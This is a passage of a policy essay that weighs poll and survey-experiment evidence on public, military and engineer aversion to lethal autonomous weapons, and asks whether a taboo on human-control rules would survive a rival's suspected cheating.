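Let *t* be the strength of the moral aversion to breaking the rule, in the same units as the payoffs of the one-time prisoner's dilemma. Defecting then brings 5 − *t* if the rival complies and 2 − *t* if it defects, while complying still brings 4 and 0. If *t* is below 1, defecting is still best whatever the rival does. If *t* is between 1 and 2, the game becomes an assurance game, in which each side does best by matching the other, so suspicion can still lead both to defect. If *t* is above 2, complying is best whatever the rival does, even without inspection. But if people feel the aversion only while they think the rival is keeping the rule, defecting against a rival they think is cheating still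 brings 2, and even a very large *t* produces only an assurance game. The effect of the aversion therefore depends on both its strength and whether it persists when people believe the other side is cheating.

### Asking people directly

The largest polls come from Ipsos, which ran several for Human Rights Watch, a group that campaigns for a ban. Ipsos told respondents that the weapons, unlike existing drones, would select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reported that 61 per cent were opposed in December 2018 and 22 per cent were not. Opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78 per cent, while half of Indians were in favour. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reported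 nearly the same overall result two years later. Of the 28 countries in that poll, only France and India lacked a majority against the weapons, with 47 and 36 per cent opposed.

In both years, 66 per cent of opponents said that such weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. This answer sounds most like a taboo, and about 40 per cent of everyone polled in 2018 gave it. But opponents could give several reasons, and 42 per cent of them in 2020 worried about technical failures, which better software might fix.

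American polls from 2026 also show majorities for human control. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, commissioned the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), for which Morning Consult questioned 2,200 adults on 6–8 March. Seventy-five per cent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment", and 73 per cent wanted to require an operator's approval before an AI-powered system could kill. Asked whether AI weapons should *ever* be allowed to decide by themselves to take a life in war, 57 per cent said no (46 per cent of all respondents said so strongly) and 29 per cent said yes. Support for human control was therefore about a quarter lower when the question was about an absolute ban rather than a requirement.

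Another Morning Consult poll, of 1,976 adults on 25 February, included the option of researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, reports that 49 per cent supported this option and 21 per cent favoured deployment, so at most 30 per cent rejected even the research. Both polls took place around the time of the Pentagon's public quarrel with Anthropic, so some people's answers may have reflected their views of the Trump administration rather than of AI weapons.

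The widest recent survey found the least evidence of a taboo. In January, Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country, the lowest-rated use was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But its average score was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

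The earlier Ipsos polls had found large majorities against autonomous weapons in most countries. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since "defence system" and "enemy units" sound more acceptable than a weapon choosing its own targets. The war in Ukraine may also have changed minds. An average can also hide a taboo, because a country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 7 has the same average as one where everybody answers 4.

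The survey also asked how strongly people agreed with statements of principle, such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Those who agreed more strongly gave the autonomous system lower scores. But a belief that AI benefits society predicted the scores about four times as strongly, which would be surprising if most people were applying a prohibition that ignores benefits.

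### What the questions leave out

In 2016 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how far Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons depends on circumstances. Of the respondents given no context, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and the rest were unsure. Others first read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that such weapons violate the "public conscience", a standard in the laws of war that campaigners for a ban invoke.

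Charli Carpenter, a political scientist whose own survey had found a majority of Americans opposed to such weapons, disputed this in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). She argued that Horowitz had given people reasons to approve but none to disapprove, such as the risk that robots would slaughter civilians or turn on their owners. Such an experiment, in her view, measures when people will set aside their conscience at an expert's invitation. She compared it to polls on torture, in which some Americans accepted the practice when told that a bomb was ticking, but a majority remained opposed throughout George W. Bush's presidency.

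Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He said he had left out a version in which the weapons perform worse because Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed. He also doubted that a neutral question reveals much, since many people have no settled view of autonomous weapons until someone asks, and some object to all weapons.

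Carpenter has the better argument about what people think is right. But Horowitz's experiment is closer to the situation in which someone might break a human-control rule. An officer who orders a crew to switch on the autonomous mode will say that it saves their comrades and works better than the alternative, and is unlikely to give a balanced account of the risks.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

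In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could strike a suspected training camp in a village using either a drone whose pilot picks the target or one whose computer does. Participants read different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, then said which drone they preferred. The first percentage in the table is the published one, and the others are approximations calculated from the published odds ratios.

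| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No comparison | 7% |
| Same risk with either drone | 13% |
| Somewhat lower with the autonomous drone | 60% |
| Much lower with the autonomous drone | 65% |

More than nine in ten people held this preference at first, but only a minority did once the machine was slightly more accurate. Much of the initial aversion evidently came from a belief that the autonomous drone was less accurate. Another 300 Americans, asked to guess the risks, put the chance of misidentification at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one.

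About a third of participants still chose the pilot after reading that he was much more likely to kill civilians. Some may have disbelieved the figures or read carelessly. The others are the most likely to hold a real taboo, because they kept to the principle even though they had been told it would put more civilians at risk.

The experiment also tested moral objections more directly. A month later, 836 of the participants answered questions about human dignity, such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Those most concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this link was not statistically significant among people who had read that the piloted drone was riskier. Telling participants that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths made no clear difference. In a separate sample of 1,037, 41 per cent thought it less ethical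 for a program to kill someone than for a pilot to do so, while 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity.

The participants who switched did so to spare civilians, which is a moral reason, so their answers do not show that people would trade the principle for military advantage. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, separate these cases by asking whether an attitude is a moral conviction and whether it concerns the weapon itself or its results. A person who is morally convinced that armies must protect civilians can drop the objection to autonomous weapons once those weapons protect civilians better. Only a conviction about the weapon itself would amount to a taboo. In two American surveys, they found that moral conviction was common but that opponents had mixed reasons, and that some attitudes depended on results, especially for civilians.

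Secretly breaking a human-control rule may not spare any civilians. The advantage of full autonomy under jamming is that more weapons hit their targets, and an operator who would accept a machine that spares villagers might still refuse one that only destroys more trucks. None of these experiments tests whether people would accept a higher risk to civilians for a purely military gain.

People outside the United States also care about errors. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, perhaps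 because some were reluctant to criticise a military technology their government is developing.

### The nuclear comparison

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that a taboo helps explain why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether the American public shared this taboo, using a method that Horowitz later adapted. Participants chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a laboratory in Syria. In one version, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. According to a reader's comment below Carpenter's article in Duck of Minerva, 39 per cent still preferred the nuclear strike and 52 per cent would have approved of it.

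The gap between the two figures means that at least 13 per cent of participants would have accepted a nuclear strike they did not prefer. This matters for operators as well as voters, because armies ask roughly the same of soldiers who have doubts.

One reply is that the public was weighing harms. When Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein repeated the experiment with different civilian death tolls, people's willingness to use nuclear weapons depended heavily on the number killed. This makes the public look more humane, but people who decide by the death toll are still weighing consequences rather than treating nuclear use as forbidden. A better reply is that Tannenwald's evidence concerned leaders, who might regard nuclear use as unthinkable even if many voters did not.

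A newer experiment suggests that some of the aversion is to the weapon itself. In *Too Brutal for War*, David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin varied the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success separately. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, the type of weapon affected Americans' choices even when the other two factors were the same. Nuclear weapons were the least preferred, behind biological and chemical ones. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons, so their rank is unknown.

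In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, the same researchers say that norms raise the political stakes because leaders have to defend such weapons to sceptical audiences. This pressure applies to a nuclear explosion, which everyone would notice, but not to a hidden autonomous mode. The threat of retaliation can also sustain restraint on nuclear weapons and gas even when the taboo is weak.

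### The people who would have to do it

There is much less evidence about soldiers and engineers than about the public. Carpenter's (2013) survey, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, found that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more than other Americans did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. Good Authority, a political science site, adds that the families of active-duty troops were more supportive than the troops themselves, possibly because relatives care most about getting the soldier home.

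This is encouraging for human control, but only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so a sample of 1,000 would include about five unless the survey sought them out. The question was also hypothetical in 2013, when no crew had yet lost drone after drone to jamming. Ukrainian officers have since had that experience and still told CSIS that people should decide whether to attack, though they were speaking to researchers from a country that supplies them with weapons. The results by age are less encouraging. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, opposition was 54 per cent among people aged 18 to 35, the group from which armies recruit, and 68 per cent among those aged 50 to 64.

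Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite a 2021 survey of AI researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues as a further sign of aversion. But a state doesn't need most researchers to be willing. If nine in ten programmers would refuse to write an autonomous mode, a ministry that needs five programmers could expect to find them by asking 50.

The refusals would still be a danger to the ministry, because 45 people would know of the plan and object to it. If each had a 1 per cent chance of talking in a year, the chance of exposure would be 36 per cent. A taboo among engineers could therefore help a rival even if it failed to stop the work. The ministry could reduce that danger by disguising the work as missile defence.

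Operators could obstruct a breach more directly. If a third of them would refuse, and each launch took a crew of four, about four crews in five would include at least one person who refused. But commanders can choose their crews, and operators have no chance to refuse if an officer switches the mode on remotely.

Nominal approval is another way around a taboo. An operator who approves a target every 20 seconds does not think he is letting a machine decide to kill, because he presses the button himself. He can sincerely believe that machines must never make this decision and still repeatedly help break the human-control rule.

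### If the rival is thought to cheat

Horowitz has said that moral qualms go away when people hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an account of a talk in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News. The article gives no percentages. If he is right, the aversion is conditional on adversaries' restraint, which leaves an assurance game.

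In the nine-country survey, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest a security dilemma, in which those who find AI frightening may be the most afraid of facing an enemy that has it, but they acknowledge that they cannot test this with their data. Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers on every question. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, distrust of Russia was also associated with more support for military AI. The effect was small, with a difference of at most about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale between complete trust and complete distrust. Trust in China made no clear difference anywhere, including Taiwan.

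On this evidence, most people prefer human control, but how strongly they prefer it depends heavily on how well the machine performs. A minority, perhaps a third of Americans if the drone experiment is a guide, may hold something closer to a taboo. The majority's aversion plausibly fades when a rival seems to be cheating, but the survey evidence for this is much weaker than for the effect of accuracy. Researchers could test it by telling serving drone crews that the enemy had secretly stopped asking operators for approval, and asking whether they would do the same.

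A government that wanted its own crews to give in would only have to convince them that such cheating was happening, not prove it. Trump's June memorandum already makes a similar claim about competitors.
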